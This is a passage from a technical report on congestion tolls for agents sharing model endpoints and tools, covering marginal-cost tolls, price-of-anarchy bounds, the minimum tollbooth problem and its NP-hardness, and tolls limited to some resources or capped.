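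No variable local toll can guarantee a price of anarchy below 2.012. The limit comes from games with identical servers, where each agent picks one of the servers available to it. A local toll depends only on the delay function, so identical servers must have identical tolls. Agents therefore still prefer the server with the lower load, just as they would without a toll, and the price of anarchy in these games without tolls already reaches 2.012.

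#### Why the marginal-cost toll has a factor of 3

Paccagnan and colleagues illustrate the result with two drivers on a small road network, and the same can happen with two agents that share tools. Suppose each agent has its own tool that does the whole job, but can instead take a detour through the other agent's tool and two more tools that nobody else uses. Each tool's delay equals the number of agents using it. If both agents use their own tools, each waits 1 and the total delay is 2. If both take the detour, each waits 3 and the total delay is 6.

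Without tolls, the detours are not an equilibrium, because an agent that went back to its own tool would share it with the other agent and wait 2 instead of 3. With the marginal-cost toll, it would also pay 1 for the delay it causes the other agent, bringing its cost to 3. It would then gain nothing by switching, so the detours become an equilibrium with three times the lowest social cost.

No game with straight-line delays can do worse than this under the marginal-cost toll. Here is a simplified version of Paccagnan and colleagues' proof for delays equal to load, where a user of a resource with load k bears 2k − 1:

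1. Let x be the load on a resource at an equilibrium and y its load at the social optimum. At the equilibrium, the users of this resource together bear x(2x − 1) on it.
2. Now imagine each agent switching, alone, to the option it has in the optimum. Of these agents, y would use this resource. Each would find a load of at most x + 1 and bear at most 2x + 1.
3. None of these switches helps the agent making it, because the starting point is an equilibrium. Summing over all agents and resources gives Σ x(2x − 1) ≤ Σ y(2x + 1).
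4. By algebra, y(2x + 1) − x(2x − 1) equals 3y² − x² minus the quantity (x − y)(x − y − 1) + 2y(y − 1). That quantity is never negative, because the product of two consecutive whole numbers never is.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give Σ x² ≤ 3 · Σ y². The left side is the social cost of the equilibrium, and Σ y² is that of the optimum.

The factor of 3 is consistent with the earlier proof that the optimum is an equilibrium, because the proof concerns the best equilibrium under the toll and the factor concerns the worst. In the two-agent game, it is still an equilibrium under the toll for both agents to use their own tools.

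The outcome under the marginal-cost toll also depends on where the agents start. Every switch that helps an agent lowers the social cost. If an operator introduces the toll when agents are at an equilibrium without tolls, and they then adjust one at a time, the social cost can't rise above its starting level, which is at most 2.5 times the optimum. It can reach 3 times the optimum only if the agents start somewhere worse or many of them move at once.

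Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of agents on a fixed network grows, which is what the continuum theory would suggest. Their own worst case instead allows the network to change with the number of agents.

#### The same tolls on ten agents and two endpoints

A toll with a better guarantee can still do worse in a particular game. Paccagnan and colleagues' formulas give the following results for the ten-agent example. Endpoint A has no toll here because its delay is constant, and a constant delay needs no toll to achieve these guarantees.

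| Toll on B | Agents on B | Social cost | Highest price of anarchy in any game with straight-line delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 10 | 91 or 100 | 2.50 |
| Best fixed local toll, about 0.87 | 9 | 91 | 2.15 |
| Best variable local toll, about 1.9 at a load of 8 | 8 | 84 | 2.012 |
| Marginal-cost toll, 4 at a load of 5 | 5 | 75 | 3.00 |

The first three rows rank in the same order by their highest social cost here as by their guarantee. The marginal-cost toll is the exception, with the worst guarantee even though it is the only toll in the table that produces the optimum. The best variable local toll is very different from it. That toll is about 1.01 for a lone user, who delays nobody, and only about 1.4 with five users, when the marginal-cost toll is 4.

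Charging an agent even when it is a resource's only user can break up bad equilibria. In the game with three endpoints, a fixed toll of 0.87 on Q would make agent 2 leave for R even if it had Q to itself, and agent 1 could then take Q. In the game with two agents, a toll of 0.87 on every tool would charge an agent 2.6 for a detour but only 0.87 for using its own tool, so neither agent would stay on the detour. But a toll this low deters few agents from B, where the marginal harm is much larger.

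An operator with a few interchangeable endpoints has good reason to prefer the marginal-cost toll, because the bad equilibria cannot arise if every agent needs only one endpoint and can use any of them. The case for a flatter toll is stronger if agents combine many tools in different ways and the operator can't predict which equilibrium they will reach.

### The best any toll could guarantee

The factors in the last column of the guarantees, 2, 5, 15 and 52, also limit what a planner could efficiently guarantee by assigning every agent to its resources, regardless of self-interest. The planner would have to find a good assignment among an enormous number of possibilities. In *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, Paccagnan and Gairing (2021) proved that guaranteeing a social cost within any smaller factor of the optimum is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can do it unless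 P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The limit for a delay function c is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

E[P · c(P)] / (x · c(x)),

where P is a random load with a Poisson distribution and mean x, and E denotes an average. The formula compares the average total delay on a resource whose load varies randomly around x with the total delay at a steady load of x. If c(x) = x, the average of P² is x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x. It is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. For polynomials, the limits are the Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set of objects into groups.

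Paccagnan and Gairing then designed tolls that match the limit and can be computed efficiently. Even the worst equilibrium under these tolls is as good as anything an efficient algorithm could guarantee if it controlled every agent. The result confirmed Caragiannis and colleagues' conjecture that the tolls they had designed for straight-line delays were the best possible. It also holds for some agents that learn by trial and error and never settle on a pure equilibrium.

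This explains why nobody has found an easily computed toll that quickly leads agents to the optimum in every game. With such a toll, one could efficiently find the optimum by computing the tolls, simulating the agents and seeing where they stop. The marginal-cost toll avoids the contradiction because agents may stop somewhere other than the optimum.

Many real systems have limits much lower than 2. Suppose each delay rises linearly with load, and each extra unit of load adds at most a fraction q of a lone user's delay. The limit is then 1 + q. If a lone request takes 10 seconds and each further one adds 1 second, q is 0.1, and suitable tolls keep every equilibrium within 10% of the optimum. Paccagnan and Gairing also used a standard formula for road delays to calculate the limit for road networks, including those of Berlin's center, Chicago and Anaheim. These limits were close to 1, because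 one more car adds very little to the time a trip takes on an empty road. An API near its rate limit is a less favorable case, because one more request can greatly increase the delay.

### How fragile the worst equilibria are

In the game with two agents, the bad equilibrium depends on a tie in which an agent bears 3 whether it stays on the detour or switches to its own tool. If one agent switches, the other's cost rises to 5 because it now shares a tool, so it goes back to its own tool, where it bears 1. The social cost stays at 6 after the first switch and falls to 2 after the second.

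Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that in any game that reaches the highest price of anarchy for its type, with or without local tolls, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the optimum. They argue that such games are unlikely to arise because they need fine-tuning, and that agents could escape these equilibria by choosing at random among equally good options.

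Hill and colleagues used a stability margin, S, to measure how firmly agents prefer an equilibrium. S is the total amount by which agents would be worse off if each alone switched to its choice in the optimum, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. They calculated upper limits on the price of anarchy for games with eight agents and delay functions up to the cube of the load. The limits fell as S rose from 0 to 1, both for marginal-cost tolls and for the best fixed and variable local tolls.

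For straight-line delays and marginal-cost tolls, the proof of the factor of 3 needs only a small change to include the stability margin. In step 3, the total cost after the imagined switches is now higher by S times the social cost. The rest of the argument gives a price of anarchy of at most 3/(1 + S). At S = 1, when agents strongly prefer their equilibrium choices, this bound is 1.5.

But a very bad equilibrium need not be fragile. In the earlier game with three agents, the bad equilibrium has a social cost of 15 and the optimum has 6. Without tolls, agents are indifferent between staying and going back to their own resources, since they would wait 5 either way. With marginal-cost tolls, each bears 7 in the bad equilibrium and would bear 8 after switching alone. The stability margin is 3 · 1/15 = 0.2, and 3/(1 + 0.2) = 2.5, exactly the ratio of 15 to 6. The tolls leave the bad equilibrium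 in place and make each agent strictly prefer staying to switching alone, so breaking ties at random no longer helps.

So the theorem makes a factor of 3 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a factor of 2.5 in an equilibrium that agents have good reason to stick to. How often such equilibria occur in practice depends on which options agents have and where they start, and experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents settle into equilibria at all. In the game with three agents, a single switch would be enough to end the bad equilibrium. If one agent went back to its own resources at a loss of 1, a second would gain 3 by doing the same, and the last would then gain 7. The social cost would go from 15 to 16, then to 13, then to 6.

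## The smallest set of tolls that produces the optimum, 1998–2021

Marginal-cost tolls apply to every resource in use that slows down with load. Fewer tolls can often produce the same optimum, and sometimes the best place for a toll is a resource that doesn't slow down. The standard example is a network that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

### One toll instead of two

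Suppose every job needs a model endpoint and then a test runner, and each comes in a fast and a slow version. The fast version's delay equals its load, while the slow version always takes 1. One unit of traffic arrives as many small jobs, so this is a continuum game. At first, output from the fast endpoint works only on the slow runner, and output from the slow endpoint works only on the fast runner. Half the traffic takes each route, and every job takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5.

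Someone then adds a free, instant converter that lets output from the fast endpoint go to the fast runner. The fast endpoint and the fast runner never take longer than 1 each, so all traffic uses both. Each then has a load of 1, and every job takes 2. The extra option has made everyone slower, an effect called Braess's paradox. The optimum is still the old division of traffic, with the converter idle, so the price of anarchy is 2/1.5 = 4/3.

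The table shows the cost of each route, tolls included, when the traffic divides as in the optimum.

| Tolls | Fast endpoint, slow runner | Slow endpoint, fast runner | Both fast, through the converter | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 on the fast endpoint, 1/2 on the fast runner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 on the converter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The marginal-cost toll is 1/2 on both the fast endpoint and the fast runner, since each has a load of 1/2 and a delay that rises by 1 per unit of load. These two tolls produce the optimum, but each job's delay plus tolls still totals 2, the same as its delay without tolls, so the whole gain goes to the toll collector. A single toll of 1/2 on the converter also produces the optimum. Nobody then uses the converter, so nobody pays the toll and the users keep the whole gain.

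Removing the converter would work just as well at this volume of traffic. But with only half a unit of traffic, the optimum sends every job through the converter, and each takes 1 instead of the 1.25 it would take without it. In this network, the toll of 1/2 produces the optimum at any volume, although some jobs pay it at lower volumes. A fixed toll usually doesn't produce the optimum at every volume.

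### Stating the problem

According to *When to Identify Is to Control* (Klimm and Matuschke, 2026), Donald Hearn and Motakuri Ramana posed the minimum tollbooth problem in 1998. The problem is to make the social optimum an equilibrium by placing tolls on as few resources as possible. Hearn's later summary of this line of work, *Computational Methods for Congestion Toll Pricing Models*, lists several things a planner might want to minimize, including the number of toll booths and the amount users pay.

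In a network, each resource is a link between two points, and a route is a chain of links. Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova (2015), in *New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem*, define the problem for a continuum game in which the planner already knows the optimal division of traffic. The delay on each link e at the optimum is then just a number, ℓ_e. The planner has to find a toll τ_e of zero or more for each link, and a distance d for each point, such that every link from a point u to a point v satisfies

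d_v ≤ d_u + ℓ_e + τ_e,

with equality if the link carries traffic in the optimum. Among all solutions, the planner wants one with the fewest positive tolls.

The distance d_v is the lowest cost, tolls included, of getting from the start to v. Adding up the conditions along a route in use shows that its total cost equals the distance of the destination. Any other route costs at least that much, so no user has a reason to switch.

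In Braess's network, the start has distance 0, the exit of the fast endpoint 1/2, the exit of the slow endpoint 1, and the end of the job 3/2. The converter leads from the point at 1/2 to the point at 1 and takes no time, so it needs a toll of at least 1/2. All the other links satisfy their conditions without tolls.

When traffic has several origins and destinations, each origin-destination pair has its own distances, but all pairs face the same tolls. The same approach works for a finite game, except that an agent considering a link it doesn't yet use must count the delay the link would have with one more agent on it.

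#### Checking a set and choosing one

To check whether tolls on certain links are enough, an operator can set every other τ_e to zero. This leaves linear inequalities in the remaining tolls and the distances. Finding numbers that satisfy them is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The software either returns suitable tolls or proves that the proposed links are not enough.

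Linear programming can also find the tolls that collect the least money. *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints* (Harks, Kleinert and colleagues, 2015) explains that the valid tolls form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and that the money collected is a linear function on it. The number of tolls is not a linear function, because a toll of 0.01 counts as much as a toll of 100, so the difficulty in minimizing that number is choosing which links to toll.

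One way to choose them is to add a yes-or-no variable for each link. MIPLIB's *MINTB*, part of a public library of test problems for optimization software, describes this version. The variable s_e is 1 if link e may have a toll and 0 if it may not, and the program minimizes the sum of all s_e subject to

τ_e ≤ M · s_e.

M is a number at least as large as any toll the solution needs. A value that is too small rules out good solutions, while a very large one slows the search because the software begins by allowing s_e to be a fraction. With M = 1,000, a toll of 5 needs an s_e of only 0.005, so the first estimate of the number of tolls is far too low to rule out many candidate solutions.

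The library includes three road networks, with traffic between many pairs of places.

| City | Links | Types of traffic | Fewest tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 24 | 32 |
| Hull (Canada) | 798 | 16 | 39 |
| Stockholm | 962 | 45 | 121 or fewer |

Hull needs tolls on about 5% of its links, while Sioux Falls needs them on 42%. Part of the difference may be that Sioux Falls has many types of traffic for such a small network, and each type adds conditions that the same tolls must meet. MIPLIB's first entry for Stockholm had a solution with 133 tolls and a proof that at least 103 are necessary. The best solution it listed fell from 126 tolls in 2018 to 121 in July 2024, and it still classed the problem as open in 2025.

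*Combinatorial Benders cuts for the minimum tollbooth problem* (Bai and Rubin, 2009) divides the task between two programs. In methods of this kind, one program selects a set of links to toll, and a linear program checks whether tolls on those links can produce the optimum. If the set fails, the linear program identifies a group of links that cannot all be toll-free, and the first program must include at least one of them in its next set. In Braess's network with no tolls, the group would be the fast endpoint, the converter and the fast runner, because together they form a route faster than those in use. The two steps repeat until a set passes.

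Other methods are not guaranteed to find the smallest set. *An Evolutionary Method* (Bai, Stamps and colleagues, 2008) tested a genetic algorithm on six networks. The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Another method, dynamic slope scaling, solves a series of linear programs that each minimize a weighted sum of the tolls. After each round, it sets the weight for a link to 1 divided by the link's last toll, so that large and small tolls each add about one to the sum.

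### Why choosing the links is hard

The minimum tollbooth problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. A proof of NP-hardness translates each instance of a known hard problem into a toll network, so that an efficient algorithm for finding the fewest tolls would also solve the known problem efficiently.

Basu and colleagues credit the first proof to Bai, Hearn and Lawphongpanich in 2010. The proof starts from the multiway cut problem, which is to remove as few links as possible from a network so that no two of several chosen points remain connected. The two problems are related because a high enough toll keeps traffic off a link, just as removing the link would. The proof requires traffic between several pairs of places, so it left open whether the problem is easier with one origin and one destination.

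#### One origin and one destination

They don't, even if every delay function is a straight line. Basu and colleagues proved this by starting from the vertex cover problem. Given some points, with lines between certain pairs, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point at one end or both.

Their toll network has a block of links for each point. In the optimum, traffic crosses a block by two routes, a direct link with a delay of 3 and a chain of three links with delays of 1, 0 and 1. Tolls must therefore add 1 to the chain, and there are two sensible ways to do this:

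- one toll of 1 on the middle link;
- two tolls of 1/2, one on each outer link.

Extra links that the optimum doesn't use prevent the planner from putting the whole toll on one outer link. A block on its own therefore needs the fewest tolls when the planner tolls only the middle link.

For each line in the original problem, the network also has two unused links that cross between the chains of the two blocks and bypass both middle links. A route that uses one of these crossings has a delay of 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5. If both blocks have a toll only on the middle link, traffic will move to this route, because everyone else bears a total of 3 in delay and tolls. Tolls on the two outer links of either block raise the total for both crossing routes to 3. At least one of the two blocks joined by each line therefore needs two tolls instead of one, unless the planner puts tolls on the crossings themselves,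 which takes at least as many tolls.

With n points, the smallest number of tolls is n plus the size of the smallest vertex cover. For example, if there are three points and a line joins each pair, the smallest cover has two points and the network needs five tolls.

Finding a nearly smallest set is hard too. Dinur and Safra had proved that, among graphs with n points, it is NP-hard to distinguish those whose smallest vertex cover has about 0.62n points from those where it has at least 0.84n. Basu and colleagues applied this result to the corresponding toll networks, which need about 1.62n and 1.84n tolls, a ratio of just over 1.1377. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to use at most 13% more tolls than necessary.

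#### When every link is in use

The crossings carry no traffic in the optimum, so an operator could close them. Basu and colleagues therefore asked whether the problem becomes easy once all unused links are removed. It stays NP-hard, but the proof does not rule out a much better approximation.

This proof starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number α becomes a block similar to Braess's network, but with two links side by side in the middle instead of one. The two zigzag routes through these links cost 4α each, and the two routes that avoid them cost 5α each. The planner needs at least two tolls to make all routes in a block cost the same. Exactly two ways of placing two tolls work, one bringing every route to 5α and the other to 6α.

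Traffic either crosses all the blocks in a row or takes a direct link that bypasses them. If the numbers add up to 2B, the direct link has a delay of 11B. With two tolls in each block and none on the direct link, the row costs 10B plus the sum of the numbers whose blocks cost 6α. The row matches the direct link only if those numbers add up to B, half the total.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, B is 3 and the direct link takes 33. The planner can bring the blocks for 1, 2 and 3 to costs of 5, 10 and 18, which also add up to 33, so six tolls are enough. If the numbers can't be split into two groups with equal sums, the planner needs more than two tolls per block.

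But one more toll is always enough in this construction. The planner can bring every block to 6α, which makes the row cost 12B, and then charge B on the direct link. The difficulty therefore concerns only a single toll, which would matter little to an operator with dozens. Basu and colleagues left open how close an efficient algorithm can get to the smallest set when every link is in use.

#### Few tolls and a finite number of agents

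An operator that expects very few tolls to be enough could try every small set. A system with 100 resources has 161,700 possible sets of three, and one with 1,000 resources has about 166 million. The number of sets of k tolls grows roughly as the number of resources to the power k. A much better algorithm would run in time f(k) · p(m), where f is any function of the number of tolls, k, and p is a fixed polynomial in the size of the system, m. Such an algorithm could remain practical in a large system when k is small.

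Nickerl's *The Minimum Tollbooth Problem in Atomic Network Congestion Games with Unsplittable Flows* (2019, published 2021) gives evidence that no such algorithm exists for finite games by proving that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of tolls. W[2] is a class of problems that each have a parameter, such as k. An algorithm of this kind for any W[2]-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class, which most researchers believe is impossible.

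The proof starts from a logical formula made up of clauses. A clause is satisfied when at least one of its variables has the required value, true or false. The task is to satisfy every clause while setting as few variables as possible to true. In the corresponding game, each clause has one agent, which travels to its destination through a variable that satisfies the clause. Other agents prevent the same variable from being used as both true and false.

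A clause's agent has a delay of 7 if it chooses "true" and 2 if it chooses "false". For each variable, another agent uses a link between these two options, and the link's delay is twice its load. A clause's agent that should choose "true" can instead enter through "false" and then take this link as its second user, for a delay of 2 + 4 = 6. This saves the agent 1 but raises the other agent's delay from 2 to 4, so the total delay rises by 1. Producing the optimum therefore requires a toll on this link for every variable set to true, and on no other links. Finding the fewest tolls would also give the fewest true variables.

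Anyone who knows the optimum of this game can see immediately which links need tolls, but Nickerl noted that the proof implies that finding the optimum is itself NP-hard. The theorem therefore doesn't show that choosing tolls is hard for an operator that already has a good assignment of agents to resources. Basu and colleagues' proofs do apply to such an operator, at least in a continuum game, because their planner already knows the optimum.

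### What the hardness results assume

The NP-hardness results, including the limit of 1.1377, rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP. Nickerl's result about small numbers of tolls relies on the stronger assumption that some problems in W[2] have no algorithm that runs in time f(k) · p(m). Nobody has proved either assumption.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the related Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three variables each. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so no such constant exists.

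This doesn't refute P ≠ NP, because the new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time. The theorist Lance Fortnow also points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithms don't speed up NP problems in general. Translating another problem into 3-SAT often adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The minimum tollbooth problem would benefit only if someone found a translation into 3-SAT that adds few enough variables.

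The refutation does remove the support for some more precise claims. The network in Basu and colleagues' proof grows only in proportion to the size of the vertex cover problem it encodes. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis had held, their proof would have implied that finding the fewest tolls can take time exponential in the number of links. That may still be true, but proving it now requires another argument.

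The hypothesis also implied that some problems in W[1], a class contained in W[2], have no algorithm that runs in time f(k) · p(m). It was therefore one of the main reasons to believe the assumption behind Nickerl's result. The refutation removes that reason but doesn't disprove the assumption, and researchers still treat W[1]-hardness as a sign that a problem is intractable. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026), which mentions the new algorithms, treats it this way two weeks after the refutation.

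### Networks in series and in parallel

Hardness results apply to worst-case networks, and many systems are simpler. Both of Basu and colleagues' proofs rely on structures like Braess's network, where a link connects the middle of one route to the middle of another. They found that an efficient algorithm can solve the problem exactly on networks without such links.

The algorithm applies to series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination. Such a network is built from single links by repeatedly joining parts end to end (in series) or side by side (in parallel). For example, the network is series-parallel if an agent chooses an endpoint and can then choose any test runner, whichever endpoint it chose.

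To make the optimum an equilibrium, the tolls must bring all routes in use to the same cost and leave no other route cheaper. For each part of the network, the algorithm lists the highest common cost that the planner can produce with each possible number of tolls:

1. Among single links side by side, every link faster than the slowest one in use needs a toll. The common cost can then be as high as the delay of the fastest link without a toll. Each further toll goes on that link and raises the limit to the delay of the next. Once every link has a toll, there is no limit.
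2. When two parts stand end to end, their costs add up. For each total number of tolls, the algorithm tries every way of dividing them between the parts and keeps the highest sum.
3. When two parts stand side by side, both must reach the same cost, so the lower of their limits applies. The algorithm again tries every division of the tolls and keeps the one with the highest limit.
4. For the whole network, the algorithm takes the smallest number of tolls that can bring all routes to the cost of the slowest route in use. It then works back through the lists to place the tolls.

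Suppose a job can use one of two endpoints, with delays of 2 and 5 at the optimum, and then one of two runners, with delays of 1 and 4. Or it can use an all-in-one service with a delay of 10. All five resources carry traffic.

| Part | Fewest tolls it needs | Highest common cost with that many | With one more toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints | 1 | 5 | No limit |
| Two runners | 1 | 4 | No limit |
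| Endpoints followed by runners | 2 | 9 | No limit |
| All-in-one service | 0 | 10 | No limit |

The slowest route, the all-in-one service, takes 10. Two tolls can raise the total of time and tolls on the other routes only to 9, so the system needs three. One solution charges 4 on the faster endpoint, 1 on the slower endpoint and 3 on the faster runner, which brings the total for every job to 10. If the endpoints and runners all slow down with use, marginal-cost tolling would put tolls on all four. If the all-in-one service took 9, two tolls would be enough.

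For a network with m links, the algorithm takes at most on the order of m³ steps, so doubling the number of links multiplies the work by at most about eight. The algorithm works because, in a series-parallel network, raising the common cost never reduces the number of tolls needed. The planner can therefore aim for the lowest possible common cost, which is the delay of the slowest route in use. Since the money collected equals the total cost users bear minus the social cost, the algorithm's tolls also collect as little as possible.

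In other networks, an operator may have to make users pay more in order to use fewer tolls. Basu and colleagues give a small example in which a common cost of 3 requires three tolls but a cost of 4 requires only two. In the block from their proof about dividing numbers, two tolls can bring the routes to a cost of 5α or 6α, but any cost in between requires four.

The algorithm also assumes that all jobs can use the same routes. If some agents can use only certain runners, they count as a separate type of traffic, and the proof no longer applies. A compatibility rule between endpoints and runners can also turn a simple series of choices into a network more like Braess's.

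### Parallel endpoints and small systems

Nickerl adapted the algorithm to finite games on series-parallel networks. For any assignment of agents to routes, optimal or not, the adapted version finds the fewest tolls that make it an equilibrium, again in a number of steps proportional to at most m³. As with other tolls in finite games, worse equilibria may remain.

For parallel endpoints, the method puts a toll on exactly those endpoints where one more user would face less than the highest delay any agent now bears. Each toll equals the difference between those two delays.

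In the example with ten agents, the optimum puts five on endpoint A, where the delay is always 10, and five on endpoint B, where the delay equals the load. The highest delay is therefore 10. One more user on A would also face a delay of 10, so A needs no toll. One more user on B would face a delay of 6, so B needs a toll of at least 4, the lower end of the range from 4 to 5 found earlier.

Suppose we add an endpoint C whose delay is six times its load. The optimum puts one agent on C, five on B and four on A, for a social cost of 6 + 25 + 40 = 71. The agent on C waits 6, but a second agent would wait 12, so no one else wants to join and C needs no toll. In a continuum game C would need a toll, because an agent too small to affect the load would see a delay well below 10 and move to C.

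In a small system, an operator can find the smallest set of tolls by checking every possible set, even if the system has no special structure. Twenty resources have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of tolls, and each takes one linear program to check. At a thousandth of a second per check, trying them all would take about 17 minutes, and starting with the smallest sets would usually end the search much sooner. Each additional resource doubles the number of sets, so at 40 resources the full search would take about 35 years, and the operator would need the yes-or-no program or one of the other methods.

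## What is lost with few tolls, and how many keep control, 2002–2026

The smallest set of tolls that produces the optimum may include one on a resource the operator can't charge for, such as another company's API. The set may also stop producing the optimum when demand or delays change. So an operator that has solved the minimum tollbooth problem exactly can still end up far from the optimum.

### When some resources stay free

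Suppose 20 agents, treated as a continuum, choose among three endpoints. Endpoint A always has a delay of 10, while B and C each have a delay equal to its own load.

| Tolls | Load on A | Load on B | Load on C | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 5 on B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 175 |
| 5 on B and 5 on C | 10 | 5 | 5 | 150 |

If the operator can toll only B, the best it can do is 175, half of the possible saving. Traffic that leaves B goes to A, since C already takes just as long. C stays at a load of 10 no matter how high the toll on B is, because its users have no reason to leave.

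If A is removed and the traffic is halved, ten units choose between B and C. Without tolls, they split evenly and the social cost is 5 · 5 + 5 · 5 = 50, which is the optimum. A toll of 2 on B alone moves one unit to C and raises the social cost to 4 · 4 + 6 · 6 = 52. Charging the marginal-cost toll on B instead, which equals B's load, would leave only 3.3 units there and raise the social cost to 55.6.

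The marginal-cost formula fails here because it ignores the harm that displaced traffic does elsewhere. When B is the only endpoint with a toll, the best toll is

τ = x_B · c_B′ − s · x_C · c_C′,

where s is the share of the traffic leaving B that ends up on C, and the rest goes somewhere that doesn't slow down. With A available, s is 0 and the best toll is 5. Without A, s is 1, the two terms cancel, and the best toll is zero.

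Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2018), in *Carpooling and the Economics of Self-Driving Cars*, warn that, for this reason, tolls on a small subset of roads may not improve welfare. They expect satellite positioning and mobile phones to make it cheap enough to charge on every street.

### The best tolls on a given set

*Taxing Subnetworks* (Hoefer, Olbrich and Skopalik, 2008) showed that raising a single toll can increase the social cost at first and then reduce it. Its example has one slow endpoint, which takes 10 plus its load, and two fast endpoints, which take only their load. The operator can toll just one of the fast endpoints. With 19 units of traffic, the results are as follows.

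| Toll | Load on the slow endpoint | Load on the free fast endpoint | Load on the tolled fast endpoint | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 180.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 181 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 8 | 179.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 181 |

A toll of up to 1 only moves traffic between two identical endpoints, which raises the social cost. Above 1, it also moves some traffic to the nearly empty slow endpoint, where it delays hardly anyone. An operator that tried a toll of 1 might therefore wrongly conclude that it should charge nothing. Even the best single toll lowers the social cost by only 1, whereas tolls of 5 on both fast endpoints would bring it down to 167.

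At a demand of about 18.7, tolls of 0 and 2.5 are equally good. Hoefer and colleagues used ties like this to prove that finding the best tolls on a given set of links is NP-hard, even with straight-line delays and only two origin-destination pairs. They chain many small networks, each with a choice between no toll and one particular toll. A second stream of traffic crosses all the tolled links, and the total delay reaches its minimum only if the chosen tolls add up to exactly half of a given sum. Finding the best tolls would therefore show how to divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

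Parallel endpoints are much easier. The operator only has to decide how much traffic to leave to the free endpoints:

1. The traffic on the free endpoints settles into its own equilibrium, in which every free endpoint in use has the same delay, L.
2. The operator divides the remaining traffic among the tolled endpoints so that their total delay is as low as possible, with none slower than L. This limit applies because a toll can make an endpoint less attractive but not more.
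3. Each tolled endpoint in use charges L minus its own delay, so that every agent bears L.

In the example with 19 units, the best choice leaves 11 units to the free endpoints, which then have a common delay of 10.5. The tolled endpoint takes the other 8 units with a delay of 8, so the toll is the difference, 2.5. For straight-line delays, Hoefer and colleagues find the best amount to leave to the free endpoints exactly and efficiently. Harks and colleagues extended the method to other delay functions, including the formula for a simple queue, where it comes as close to the best tolls as the operator likes. The social cost can have several low points as the amount left to the free endpoints varies. For these functions, though, it has only one between consecutive points at which another free endpoint comes into use, so the algorithm searches each interval separately.

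#### Choosing where to charge

An operator that can set only k tolls also has to decide where to put them. According to Harks and colleagues, Verhoef proposed several heuristics for this in 2002 and tested them on fairly small networks. Harks and colleagues later proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total delay within any constant factor of the best that k tolls can achieve. The proof must involve steep delay functions, because when the delay functions are straight lines, total delay without any tolls is within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum.

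Their experiments were more encouraging. They calculated the optimum for a road network, then repeatedly raised tolls on roads that carried more traffic than in the optimum and lowered them on roads that carried less. In most of the test networks, tolling a small number of roads was enough to reduce total travel time significantly.

#### Capped tolls

Contracts or customers may also limit how high a toll can be. Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer (2010), in *On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games*, give each link its own maximum toll. Allowing tolls only on a given set of links is a special case, in which every other link has a maximum of zero. They find that capped tolls can still greatly reduce the price of anarchy, provided the caps are not too low on links whose delay rises steeply.

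The two endpoints from earlier in the report show why steepness matters. Ten units of traffic can go to A, which has a delay of 10, or to B, where the operator may charge at most 3.

| Delay on B | Social cost without a toll | With a toll of 3 | Optimum | Toll needed for the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 79 | 75 | 5 |
| 10 · (x/10)¹⁰ | 100 | 71 | 28 | 9.1 |

On the straight line, the capped toll achieves 84% of the possible saving. On the steep curve it achieves only 40% and leaves the social cost at 2.5 times the optimum. API delays often resemble the steep curve, so a cap set to keep customers happy could remove most of a toll's benefit.

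An operator may also have to charge the same price everywhere. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) studies networks where users can pay to go ahead of others on each link. When delay on each link grows linearly with traffic and each link has its own price, equal to the harm a priority user does to others, every equilibrium is optimal. With one price for all links, the price of anarchy can be 4/3 even at the best single price.

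Tolling is more complicated still when agents differ in how much they mind paying, the case studied in *Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players* (Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer, 2014). On parallel endpoints, tolls can produce a given division of traffic only if users who mind paying more are on endpoints at least as slow as those of users who mind paying less. The table includes the paper's results.

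| Setting | Difficulty of finding the best tolls | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel endpoints, straight-line delays, given set | Efficient | Hoefer and colleagues |
| Parallel endpoints, queue delays, given set | Efficient to any chosen accuracy | Harks and colleagues |
| Parallel endpoints, straight-line delays, capped tolls | Efficient | Bonifaci and colleagues |
| Parallel endpoints, finite number of agents of different sizes, capped tolls | NP-hard | Jelinek and colleagues |
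| Network with one origin and destination, users who mind paying to different degrees, capped tolls | NP-hard | Jelinek and colleagues |
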